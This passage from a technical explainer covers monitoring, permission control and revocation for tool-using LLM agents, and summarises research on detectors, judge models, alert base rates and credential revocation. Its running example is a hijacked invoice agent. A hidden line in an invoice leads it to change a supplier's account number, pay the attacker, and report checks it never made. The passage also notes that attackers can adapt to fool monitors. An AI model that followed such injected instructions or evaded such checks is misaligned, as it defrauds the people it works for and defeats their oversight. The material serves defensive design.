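| Volume | A few hundred payments an hour | Thousands of payments, or a run of refused calls |
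| Data flows | The amount passes from the invoice to the bank | The supplier list turns up in an outgoing email |
| Report compared with logs | The agent reports that the outside firm confirmed the supplier, and the log contains that call | The agent reports the same thing, but the log contains no such call |

The comparison in the last row depends on the gateway's log, which the agent can't edit. A hijacked agent can write anything in its report to the clerk, but it can't add a call to that log.

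### Rules over sequences of actions

The company could require that every payment follow a successful verification of the same supplier. A monitor would apply the rule like this:

1. It turns each relevant call into a short event, such as "verified 4471" or "pay 4471", and discards details that no rule needs.
2. It stores the events in order, with their times.
3. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor looks for an earlier verification of that supplier.
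4. If it finds one, it allows the payment. Otherwise it reports a violation and can block the call.

This would stop the altered invoice if the agent relied on the hidden note and skipped the verification. The monitor doesn't need to detect the note or have the right account number.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one such system, Agent-C, which checks whether the record would still obey the rules with the proposed call added. In one example, a customer-service agent must establish who a user is before looking up a social security number. *VIGIL* (2026) similarly extends the reference monitor from rules about single actions to rules about everything an agent has done in a run.

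In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on recorded agent runs. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, which would make them useless for blocking payments.

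The problem is mostly with the recordings. AgentDojo's users give only one instruction, so the runs contain no approvals and the rules fired on every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden verbs would have worked just as well.

A more specific rule did better. It allowed a payment to payee $p$ only if the agent had already come across $p$ in the account data:

$$\text{pay}(p) \text{ at time } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{known}(p) \text{ at some earlier time } t' < t$$

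The specific rule raised false alarms in 24.0% of harmless banking runs, down from 44.0% with the general rule on payments, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but in 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the specific rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none.

Rules tend to miss harm nobody anticipated. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks in which innocent-looking steps add up to something harmful. In 136 of them, none of the five rules covered the final action. Rules also flag legitimate exceptions, such as a payment to a supplier a clerk has verified by phone. The company could reduce these errors by logging more. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data and the number of any approval.

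### Statistical baselines

A baseline describes how an agent usually behaves. To build one, the company collects ordinary sessions and turns each into numbers, such as the count of payments or the share of calls that send data out. The monitor then measures how far a new session departs from the average. For a single number $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the typical spread), the simplest measure is

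$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the invoice agent normally prepares 600 payments an hour with a standard deviation of 40, and the monitor raises an alert when $z$ exceeds 4. At the end of the month the agent prepares 800 payments in an hour, $z$ reaches 5, and staff receive a false alarm. One fraudulent payment of 8,400 euros hardly changes the hourly count, so the monitor misses it. A baseline for account numbers would be more useful, because suppliers rarely change banks.

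*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests which information helps detect attacks. Its detector represents a session as a network of tool calls. It links consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from one tool's reply reappears in the other's arguments. The second kind of link can reveal that a stolen file is being copied into an email.

Zavrak evaluated detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Detectors given only tool names, reply lengths and a crude code for the arguments reached about 0.64. A fairly simple method that was also given the text of arguments and replies reached 0.975. This makes sense for the altered invoice, where the sequence of calls may look normal and only the account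 number is wrong.

The higher figure may overstate how well the method works. The harmless sessions came from eight models, but the attacked ones all came from one, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's typical behaviour. Zavrak did find and correct another problem. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the weaker detector's score rose from 0.640 to 0.898 because it had learned which tools went with which task.

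Baselines also become less reliable as an agent's tools change, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. One of their detectors combined counts of each tool's use with ten measures of behaviour, such as how often the agent repeated a call. It flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions when the tools were familiar, but 65.7% when the researchers hid all the tool names to imitate an agent with new tools.

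When detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, were tested on AgentDojo, they all did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One detector that read the full text had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, but AgentDrift's generator had left traces of its templates in the sessions. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. A company that buys a detector with an excellent test score therefore still needs to try it on its own agents.

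The trained detectors in both studies learned from labelled examples of attacks. Most companies have plenty of ordinary sessions but few or no known attacks, and a baseline built only on ordinary sessions would probably do worse.

### A second model as judge

Neither fixed rules nor averages can easily determine whether an unfamiliar action serves the user's request. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, gives this job to a second model. The design has four layers: a sandbox, intent verification, limited tokens for communication between agents, and a permanent log. Intent verification works as follows:

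1. The agent proposes a high-risk call, such as running a command or sending a web request.
2. Software outside the agent puts the original task and the proposed call into a fixed prompt.
3. The judge model answers ALLOW or BLOCK and gives a one-sentence reason.
4. The system carries out the call or blocks it, and logs blocked calls.

Ge tested the judges on 1,081 tool calls in Chinese and a machine-translated English version. Of these calls, 577 were malicious. The table covers the attacks that used injected instructions or poisoned documents:

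| Judge | Malicious calls blocked (Chinese, English) | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that would be correct if 1% of calls were malicious | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5%, 95.0% | 34.1%, 23.7% | 2.8%, 3.9% | 2.0 to 2.2 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2%, 98.5% | 9.7%, 20.1% | 9.3%, 4.7% | 0.9 to 1.2 seconds |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0%, 95.4% | 3.2%, 12.3% | 22.7%, 7.3% | 1.0 to 1.1 seconds |
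| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9%, 92.6% | 1.9%, 6.7% | 32.8%, 12.3% | 2.8 to 3.0 seconds |

In the last row, GPT-4o-mini reviews only the calls that Qwen3.5-9B flags, and the system blocks a call only if both models flag it. This considerably reduces false alarms but lets through a few more attacks.

The judges had more trouble with malicious plugins, which do what the user asked but also something harmful. The judges that didn't block most plugins caught between 75% and 94% of the malicious ones. The altered invoice is a similar case. If the task is to pay supplier invoices and the call pays supplier 4471, the call matches the task, and a judge given only those two things cannot detect that the account belongs to an attacker.

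GPT-4o-mini wrote the test calls and was also one of the judges, which may have helped it. However, Qwen3.5-9B, from another company, blocked about as many attacks. Ge also ran 100 calls through all four layers, which stopped 96% of the malicious calls and 16% of the harmless ones. Every block came from the judge, so this test provides little evidence about the other three layers.

The judge also slows the agent down. The invoice agent can make two calls a second, but a judge that takes a second to check each one would cut that to one at most. Ge recommends using the judge for high-risk calls and sending low-risk ones through a faster route.

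A judge can decide better if it also has the agent's earlier actions. Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a model the user's request and the list of calls so far, and uses it to judge whether the latest call serves a goal the user didn't set. The list would show that the invoice agent had skipped verification, but it might not show that this was unusual. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 without training on the benchmark. Its yes-or-no decisions flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones.

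Using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, helped on AgentDojo, where AlignmentCheck's prompt flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, but the same setup flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions in AgentDrift.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alert is real is therefore

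$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0089$$

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes two minutes to investigate and the invoice agent works at full speed, the company needs more than two people investigating alerts full time. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless action in 11,000.

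Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to spot attacks does. Real operations can be worse than the example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

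Tests of agent monitors usually obscure how many false alerts the monitors would produce when attacks are rare. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They calculated that at an attack rate of 2%, their combined detector, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would produce 12.2 false alerts for every real one.

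Small error rates also add up over a task. If the invoice agent makes four calls per invoice and the monitor's mistakes are independent, about 4% of harmless invoices will trigger at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that one filter that looks for injected instructions in tool outputs flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of tasks.

Sorting alerts by severity makes the workload more manageable. Imagine that 20,000 of the million actions are payments to new or recently changed accounts, and that these include 80 of the 100 harmful actions. If the monitor has the same error rates throughout, the alerts divide as follows:

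| Queue | Harmful actions | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to new or changed accounts | 80 | 72 | 199 | 27% |
| Everything else | 20 | 18 | 9,800 | 0.2% |
| Both together | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Staff can read the first queue in about nine hours instead of spending 336 hours on both. The improvement comes from looking where harm is more common, not from a more accurate monitor, but it leaves 18 real alerts in the second queue, which people may never read. The company should also judge severity by the type of action and the amount at stake, rather than by the agent's own description of what it is doing.

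A second round of checking can remove more false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent investigating ordinary security alerts kept 97.1% of the real ones and dismissed 73.4% of the false ones. If it did equally well on the urgent queue above, about 70 real alerts and 53 false ones would remain. This estimate is optimistic because both stages may make mistakes on the same cases.

Human reviewers also dismiss some real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled analysts who judge 90% of real attacks correctly. When they reviewed every alert instead of about one in eight, the rate of false alarms that led to action fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected fell from 97.1% to 88.5%. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a complete pipeline for detecting and sorting alerts. The pipeline kept 61% of attacks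 at 5.8 false positives a day, but its results depended heavily on how many alerts the analysts had time to review.

### Letting suspicion reduce authority

A monitor can do something milder than stopping the agent. AGENTCAP, the enforcement point from the previous section, gives each agent a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use two rules to update it:

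$$t' = t \times (1 - 0.3) \;\text{ after an anomaly} \qquad t' = t + 0.01 \times (1 - t) \;\text{ after a normal outcome}$$

An anomaly can be a call that AGENTCAP refused, or one it allowed but the company's own software labelled suspicious. Three in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second, AGENTCAP revokes the agent's permissions to change anything. After the third, it revokes all remaining permissions and confines the agent to a sandbox.

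Payments stop sooner, because the sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for each new payment token. One anomaly leaves the agent at 0.56, which is 0.44 short of full trust. Every normal outcome shrinks that gap by 1%, and the agent can pay again once the gap is no more than 0.2:

$$0.44 \times 0.99^{n} \le 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 78.5$$

So the agent needs 79 normal outcomes. One anomaly would lower even a perfect score to 0.7, and the agent would temporarily be unable to make payments.

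If each successful call counts as a normal outcome, the invoice agent could reach 79 normal outcomes in 40 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to investigate. For payments, the company would do better to restore the permission only after a person has looked at the anomaly.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the score depends on a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest agent has only a 45% chance of completing 79 calls without another alarm. Leaving the sandbox out of the calculation, its long-run score would average about 0.77, so it would be unable to make payments much of the time.

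Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings. The agent reached the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial succeeded. This shows that the settings give sensible results in a short test, but doesn't measure how often false alarms would interrupt a day's work.

Other designs account for the risk of the action. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) recalculates an agent's permissions at every step. An agent must have enough trust overall and also pass any specific checks that a permission requires, so a good record elsewhere can't make up for a failed check.

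Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, propose dividing trust by risk:

$$\text{safety margin} = \frac{\text{trust in the agent's information} \times \text{trust in its plan}}{\text{risk of the action}}$$

The system carries out the action if the margin is high, asks a person if it is moderate, and refuses if it is low. Suppose the two trust values are 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.72. A database lookup with a risk of 0.2 has a margin of 3.6, while a payment with a risk of 0.9 has a margin of 0.8. If the company requires a margin of at least 1 for any action and at least 2 to act without approval, the system carries out the lookup and refuses the payment. The idea is sensible, but the precision is misleading without a good way to choose the numbers. For example, an invoice agent that doesn't notice the hidden line might give its own plan a trust of 0.95.

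### Whether behaviour can be verified in advance

A company might prefer to prove, before using an agent, that it will never misbehave. Shi, Du and colleagues argue that this is impossible. They rely on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Their proof uses the halting problem, a famous result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop:

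1. Suppose a perfect verifier could tell whether any given agent would ever take a forbidden action.
2. Choose any program, and build an agent that ignores outside instructions, runs the program, and deletes the computer's main directory only if the program stops.
3. The verifier's answer about this agent would reveal whether the program stops.
4. Since no procedure can do this for every program, the perfect verifier can't exist.

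The proof is sound, but it only rules out a verifier that works for every possible agent. It may still be possible to prove something useful about one particular agent, especially a simple one. A real agent also has limited memory, and its owner can limit the number of calls it makes, so in principle one could check every possible case. An agent that reads email could receive far too many different emails for this to work in practice, but that is a different obstacle from the one in the theorem.

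A more serious objection is that a company doesn't have to predict what an agent will attempt if it can refuse the action. If an enforcement point blocks deletion of the main directory, every deletion request from the agent in the proof will fail. Shi, Du and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that static access control is "structurally incapable of governing probabilistic agent behaviors". Fixed permissions can prevent forbidden actions, but not the misuse of permitted ones. In the survey's example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links.

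The survey extends its argument to checks made while the agent is running, because a harmless first step may lead to a harmful one later. But a monitor can allow the first step and refuse the later one. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what such monitors can achieve. He considered monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a policy. They can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. Such a policy must meet these conditions:

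- the monitor can judge each run by itself, without knowing what the program might have done in other runs
- once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it
- every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first file read moves it to the second state, where it blocks any attempt to send a message, whatever the purpose.

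Access control meets the conditions, but a rule that every user will eventually get access to a resource doesn't, because access might still come later, however long a user has waited. Adding a time limit makes the rule a safety property. Even then, a monitor that can only stop a program can't make it act. It could detect that the invoice agent had missed a payment deadline, but it couldn't make the payment.

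Information flow, meaning what people can infer about secret data from a system's behaviour, also fails the conditions because it depends on what the system would have done with different data. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. Such a rule prevents some leaks but also blocks many harmless messages. This helps explain why the systems in the previous section that track information flow did less useful work.

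For the invoice agent, "never pay an account that is not on file" and "never pay before verifying the supplier" are safety properties. Schneider also showed that several monitors working together enforce all their policies, so the company can write the two rules separately. The company cannot tell from a record of calls whether the agent followed a rule such as "act in the company's interest". A judge model can only estimate that, and it will sometimes be wrong.

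### Attackers who know about the monitor

Most of these tests used attackers who did not adapt to the monitor. Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who did. Abbasi and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers either, but they found that some detectors relied on features of the data that an attacker can influence. Ge tried a small set of calls written to mislead the judges, and the judges caught far fewer of them.

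An attacker may also corrupt the history that a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues found this weakness in their payee rule and fixed it by trusting a payee only when the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. The fix stopped all the evasions they tested and added no false alarms. It wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the database that answered the lookup.

A judge model shares weaknesses with the agent it watches, since both are language models and the same misleading text may influence both. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by withholding tool outputs from the judge, but this also hides evidence that might have helped. Using a judge from another provider may also help, though the two models could still make the same mistakes. A baseline that keeps learning from recent sessions may gradually come to treat an attacker's activity as normal, so staff should review changes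 to it as they would review a change to the payment policy.

The agent must not be able to change the monitor's settings or logs, and if the monitor crashes, payments should wait until it is working again. The company should also decide beforehand which alerts pause the agent automatically and who responds to the rest outside the accounts department's working hours.

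## Keeping identity, permissions and revocation consistent across systems

When staff pause a suspicious agent, the pause works only in the systems that are notified of it. The mailbox, the company database, the outside firm and the bank each have their own account name for the invoice agent, permission rules, saved decisions and log. Even if each follows its rules correctly, the four together can allow something nobody approved.

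Suppose staff give the agent permission to correct suppliers' addresses, and the database has only one permission for editing a supplier's record. The hidden line in the invoice tells the agent to change the account number before paying:

| Time | System | Its name for the agent | What the agent does | Why the system allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:01 | Mailbox | mail-reader-2 | Reads the invoice | The agent may read the invoices folder |
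| 14:00:03 | Company database | invoice-agent | Changes supplier 4471's account number | The agent may edit supplier records |
| 14:00:04 | Outside firm | client-88 | Verifies supplier 4471 | The supplier is a genuine company |
| 14:00:06 | Bank | AP-07 | Pays 8,400 euros | The amount is within the limit and the account matches the record |

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can exceed its authority through a series of steps that each look reasonable. The agent can drift by using data its task doesn't need, calling tools it isn't authorised to use, affecting other people or systems, or leaving lasting effects after a one-off task. To detect this drift, the four systems need to agree on which agent is acting, what its permissions mean, whether they are still valid, and what has already happened.

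### Which agent this is

The company can link the four names in the table to one entry in its agent registry. The agent also needs a name that other organisations can recognise. A practical choice is to pair its assigned name (the subject) with whoever assigned it (the issuer). The issuer matters because another customer of the outside firm may also have an "invoice-agent". For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a separate namespace for each customer organisation.

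The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security notices between systems. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) allows a notice to identify its subject by an email address, an issuer plus a subject identifier, or a single token. A notice can also identify its subject by combining fields such as user, device, session, application and organisation.

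There is no separate field for an agent, so the company and the bank may record it differently. The bank might record the clerk as the user and the agent as the application. If the company's notice names the agent as the user, it will match none of the bank's sessions. A notice with too few fields can match too many sessions, because a missing field matches anything. If the company names only the clerk, the bank may end all the clerk's sessions, including those that don't involve the agent.

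Names also change. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July 2026 revision binds an agent's client credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, so the agent must register again if that server changes. The bank may then still list the agent's old name. The company can find leftover accounts by regularly comparing each system's active agent accounts with its own registry.

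### What a permission means

In the example, staff meant to allow "correct the address", but the database allowed "edit the record". Splitting this into two permissions would fix the immediate problem. A broader solution is for many applications to use one permission system.

Google's Zanzibar stores permissions and answers permission checks for services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019). Each permission takes the form "user U has relation R to object O", where the relation might be "viewer" or "editor". Developers can add general rules, for example that every editor is also a viewer.

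Zanzibar gives applications a common language for defining permissions, but each application's developers decide what a relation covers, so two applications could use "editor" for different powers. By 2019, developers had written more than 1,500 sets of definitions, with a median length of about 500 lines.

Systems from different suppliers can use a common interface instead. In January 2026, members of the OpenID Foundation approved a standard that lets enforcement points query a decision service (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). The database and the gateway in front of the bank could then consult the same service, which could apply a rule that no agent may pay an account it has changed. The service would need a record of the agent's earlier edits, because the payment request doesn't include them.

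Permissions can stop matching what was intended even when nobody edits them. If a software update adds account numbers to a supplier record that used to hold only addresses, everyone who could edit the record can now edit the account numbers too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that a permission granted for one purpose can silently extend to another. It also finds that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this.

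*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes outdated as work proceeds. A token may still be valid after the agent finishes the task or the user changes the instructions. Asking for approval again at set points would help, but frequent requests encourage people to choose "remember my approval".

### Whether a permission still holds

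Suppose staff revoke the agent's authority to pay, but the bank has a copy of an earlier decision in the form of a valid token. If the agent makes $v$ calls a second and the bank takes $t$ seconds to learn of the revocation, the number of further actions is at most

$$D = v \times t$$

At two calls a second, the choice of method makes a large difference:

| How the bank learns of the revocation | Longest delay | Further actions |
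|---|---|---|
| A 60-minute token expires | 60 minutes | 7,200 |
| A five-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 600 |
| A notice arrives | 10 seconds | 20 |
| The bank asks before every action | Almost none | Only those already in progress |
| A token runs out after 50 uses | Depends on the agent's speed | 50 |

If the bank relies on expiry alone, it checks the token's signature and time limit itself and never contacts the company. This is fast and works during a network failure, but if the company changes or withdraws the agent's permissions, the bank won't know until the token expires. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but require more frequent renewals.

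Checking with the authorisation server before every action gives the most current answer, but it adds a delay and makes each payment depend on that server. The delay can be small. Google's Zanzibar handled more than 10 million requests a second and answered over 95% of permission checks within 10 milliseconds, but it ran inside Google's own network, whereas a bank would have to reach a server at each customer.

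The limit on uses that South suggests caps the number of calls a credential allows, so a faster agent only runs out sooner. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that made 100 calls per unit of time and whose credential was revoked at the start. The agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls when its credential lasted 60 units, 2,400 when it checked for revocation every 23 units, 500 when notice of the revocation took five units to arrive, and 50 when the credential allowed 50 uses. The simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic, because these results follow directly from its settings.

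Use limits worked less well with slower agents. In a simulated payment system with ten agents, they allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised actions, compared with 29.9 for expiry and 14.9 for notices. Parakhin recommends use limits for agents that make more than about ten calls a second, and the invoice agent is much slower than that.

The limit also applies to each permission separately. If the agent has tokens for the mailbox, database and bank, each good for 50 uses, it could still make 150 calls. Parakhin acknowledges that the limit controls the number of actions but not their harm.

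### How a revocation notice travels

The Shared Signals Framework covers the delivery of notices. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), set out by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, defines what many of them mean. For the invoice agent, they could work together like this:

1. The bank sets up a stream with the company's login provider and lists the kinds of notice it wants. It can have the provider send notices as they arise or collect them itself at intervals.
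2. Staff revoke the agent's session. The provider writes a notice and signs it.
3. The bank receives the notice and verifies the signature, the sender and the intended recipient.
4. The bank finds the sessions that match the subject and ends them.

A simplified notice might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "company login provider",
  "aud": "bank",
  "txn": "incident 88",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
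    "iss": "company login provider",
    "sub": "invoice agent, copy 3"
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Changed an account before paying it" },
      "event_timestamp": "14:00:20"
    }
  }
}
```

Other CAEP notices report a change to a credential, a risk level, or the contents of a token. The company could use a notice about the token's contents to lower the agent's payment limit from 10,000 to 2,000 euros without ending its session. CAEP doesn't decide what a token should permit in the first place, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out.

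Step 4 is up to the bank. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment choose its response, from treating a notice as information to enforcing it automatically. The company's contract with the bank should therefore specify the response and a maximum delay.

A notice can also get lost. If someone pauses the stream, the sender should keep the waiting notices but may drop some. If someone disables it, the sender keeps none. Silence could mean that nothing has happened or that the connection has failed, so the bank can request a test notice and check that it arrives. An attacker might try to remove the agent from the stream, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow senders to continue sending notices for a while after a removal. Five-minute tokens would still limit the damage from a lost notice to 600 calls.

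The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the SSF and CAEP specifications in September 2025. Companies first tested products against the final versions that October (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets minimum requirements so that different products work together. In September 2026, its working group decided to revise the draft and restart the reviews (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

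The July draft requires a product to support only one of three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials, or reporting whether a device complies with security policy. A bank could buy a compliant product that handles device notices but ignores revoked sessions. The draft also doesn't include notices about changes in risk.

### Delegated and queued work

Revoking the invoice agent's token may not stop the agents it has delegated to, a problem South calls "largely unsolved". The Coalition for Secure AI wants revoking a token to also cancel every later delegation that depends on it.

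Cancelling the whole chain can remove authority that is still valid. For example, the outside firm's agent may also be working for the company's legal department under separate authority. *VERA* (2026) tested this with 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. Cancelling everything below a delegation revoked too much for an average of 46.9% of delegations (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 64.8%). Revoking only within one organisation's systems revoked too little for 61.6% (45.6% to 76.7%). These intervals are wide, and the exact figures depend on the workflows. Revoking authority more precisely requires a record of every source of an agent's authority.

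Credentials can also depend on a heartbeat. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running, or its sub-agents' credentials lapse. This limits how long abandoned sub-agents can continue, but a network fault could stop legitimate ones too.

Work that another system has already accepted is harder to stop. Suppose the invoice agent schedules a payment for Friday and staff revoke its token on Monday. If the bank checks authority only when it accepts the order, it will still pay on Friday. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that a cancelled task, a revoked token and a stopped process do not together show that such work has ended. They propose these steps:

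1. A central ledger retires the authority, so that nobody can issue new tokens under it.
2. Every connected system installs a "fence", which checks each action at the moment of completion and refuses it if it depends on the retired authority.
3. The systems account for jobs and messages still travelling between them.
4. A verifier reports that the authority is inactive, that it is still active somewhere, or that the evidence is insufficient.

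If work also has valid authority from another source, the systems can explicitly reassign it to that authority and let it continue. They never treat a timeout as success.

Zhu and Wang tested late actions in small simulations with no real outside providers. Two runs that only cancelled the task still accepted a late action, and so did one that retired the authority without installing fences. All four runs with fences rejected it. The method depends on every provider's cooperation, so if a bank offers no way to inspect or block a scheduled payment, the verifier can only report an unknown result.

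Nor can revocation remove what the agent has already read, as Parakhin notes.

### Old permissions and new data

Even inside one organisation, servers may hold copies of permissions from slightly different times. Pang and colleagues explain the resulting "new enemy" problem with an example. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add new text. Bob should not see the new text, but he will if a server checks an old copy of the list.

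Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token called a "zookie", which records a time rather than granting access:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie containing the current time.
2. The service stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
3. When Bob tries to open that version, the service sends the zookie along with its permission check.
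4. Zanzibar uses a copy of the permissions at least as recent as the zookie. That copy includes Bob's removal, so Zanzibar refuses.

If $T$ stands for the time of each event, the method ensures that

$$T_{\text{removal}} < T_{\text{new text}} \le T_{\text{permissions used}}$$

Consistent permission checks depend on timestamps that put related changes in the right order, even when different servers record them. Zanzibar, Google's authorization system, gets these timestamps from the Spanner database. The method is practical because most checks don't need very fresh data. A request can carry a zookie, a token that sets how fresh the data must be. A nearby server could usually answer requests with a zookie more than ten seconds old, and these were about 100 times as common as requests with a newer one.

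In Zanzibar, Google's authorisation system, a token called a zookie ensures that new content is checked against permissions at least as recent as the content. This may not protect a payment, which can happen without any new content. If staff revoke the agent's authority to pay without changing any content, a check with an old zookie could still use permissions from before the revocation. Zanzibar always checks edits against the latest permissions, and a company using a similar system should do the same for payments. Zanzibar's ordering guarantee also covers only changes within the system, so it wouldn't establish the order of changes at the bank and the company.

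Agents can hold outdated data as well as outdated permissions. The July 2026 MCP revision requires servers to state how long a client may reuse certain results, including lists of tools and the contents of documents. If the company's server let clients reuse a supplier's record for five minutes, the agent might use an account number that staff had corrected four minutes earlier. The enforcement point should fetch the record again before each payment.

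### When the authority is unreachable

If the bank can't reach the company's authorisation server, it can refuse requests ("fail closed") or accept them based on earlier decisions ("fail open"). An attacker who overwhelms the server can then stop all payments if the bank fails closed, or keep using revoked credentials if it fails open.

Pang and colleagues assume that applications will refuse access when Zanzibar doesn't answer, which is why it needed to be reliable. Over three years, it was available more than 99.999% of the time. Each quarter, it had less than two minutes of complete global downtime and fewer than 13 minutes in which over 10% of requests failed. Few companies could match this. If the bank kept using old access decisions during a 13-minute outage, a revoked invoice agent could make up to 1,560 more calls.

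The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that gateways refuse requests from highly capable agents during a failure, with a planned fallback such as stopping the agent or sending its work to a person. The right choice also depends on the action. The invoice agent could keep looking up orders for a few minutes under an earlier decision, because a short delay in revoking that access would usually do little harm. Payments should wait until the bank has checked the agent's authority again.

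If the authorisation server must wait for every system to confirm a revocation notice, one offline system can hold up the whole process. The server should block new tokens immediately and keep a list of systems that have not confirmed, so staff can contact them directly.

### Following one request through every log

After the fraudulent payment, an investigator has four logs, each with a different name for the agent. Timestamps may not help much in matching the entries, because the systems' clocks can differ by a few seconds and the agent may be processing many invoices at once. A trace identifier links the entries by giving every call made for one invoice the same unique value.

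The July 2026 MCP revision documents how to carry such identifiers in the `_meta` part of each message. It follows the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting records from software. The `traceparent` field identifies the whole request and the step that made the current call. The `tracestate` field holds extra data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds other details that later systems may need.

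The same revision removed MCP's session identifiers, so investigators can no longer use them to group calls. Trace identifiers are a good replacement when every system passes them on. If the outside firm's gateway drops the field, investigators can't use it to link calls before the gateway to those after it. Software outside the model should also start a new trace for each invoice. Otherwise one trace could cover a whole day's work, or a hijacked agent could attach its actions to someone else's request.

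A trace identifier doesn't prove that anyone authorised an action. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the identifier with the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the decision and its reason, and the version of the policy. In the example, the joined record would show that one agent changed the account number three seconds before making the payment. A system that checked this record against a rule quickly enough could stop the payment, rather than only help explain it afterwards.

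### Sharing suspicion

A mail filter may find the hidden text after the agent has read the invoice. The company can then notify the bank through CAEP that the agent's risk has risen from low to high, and explain why. The bank might require a person to approve the next payment, and the company's enforcement point could lower the agent's trust score.

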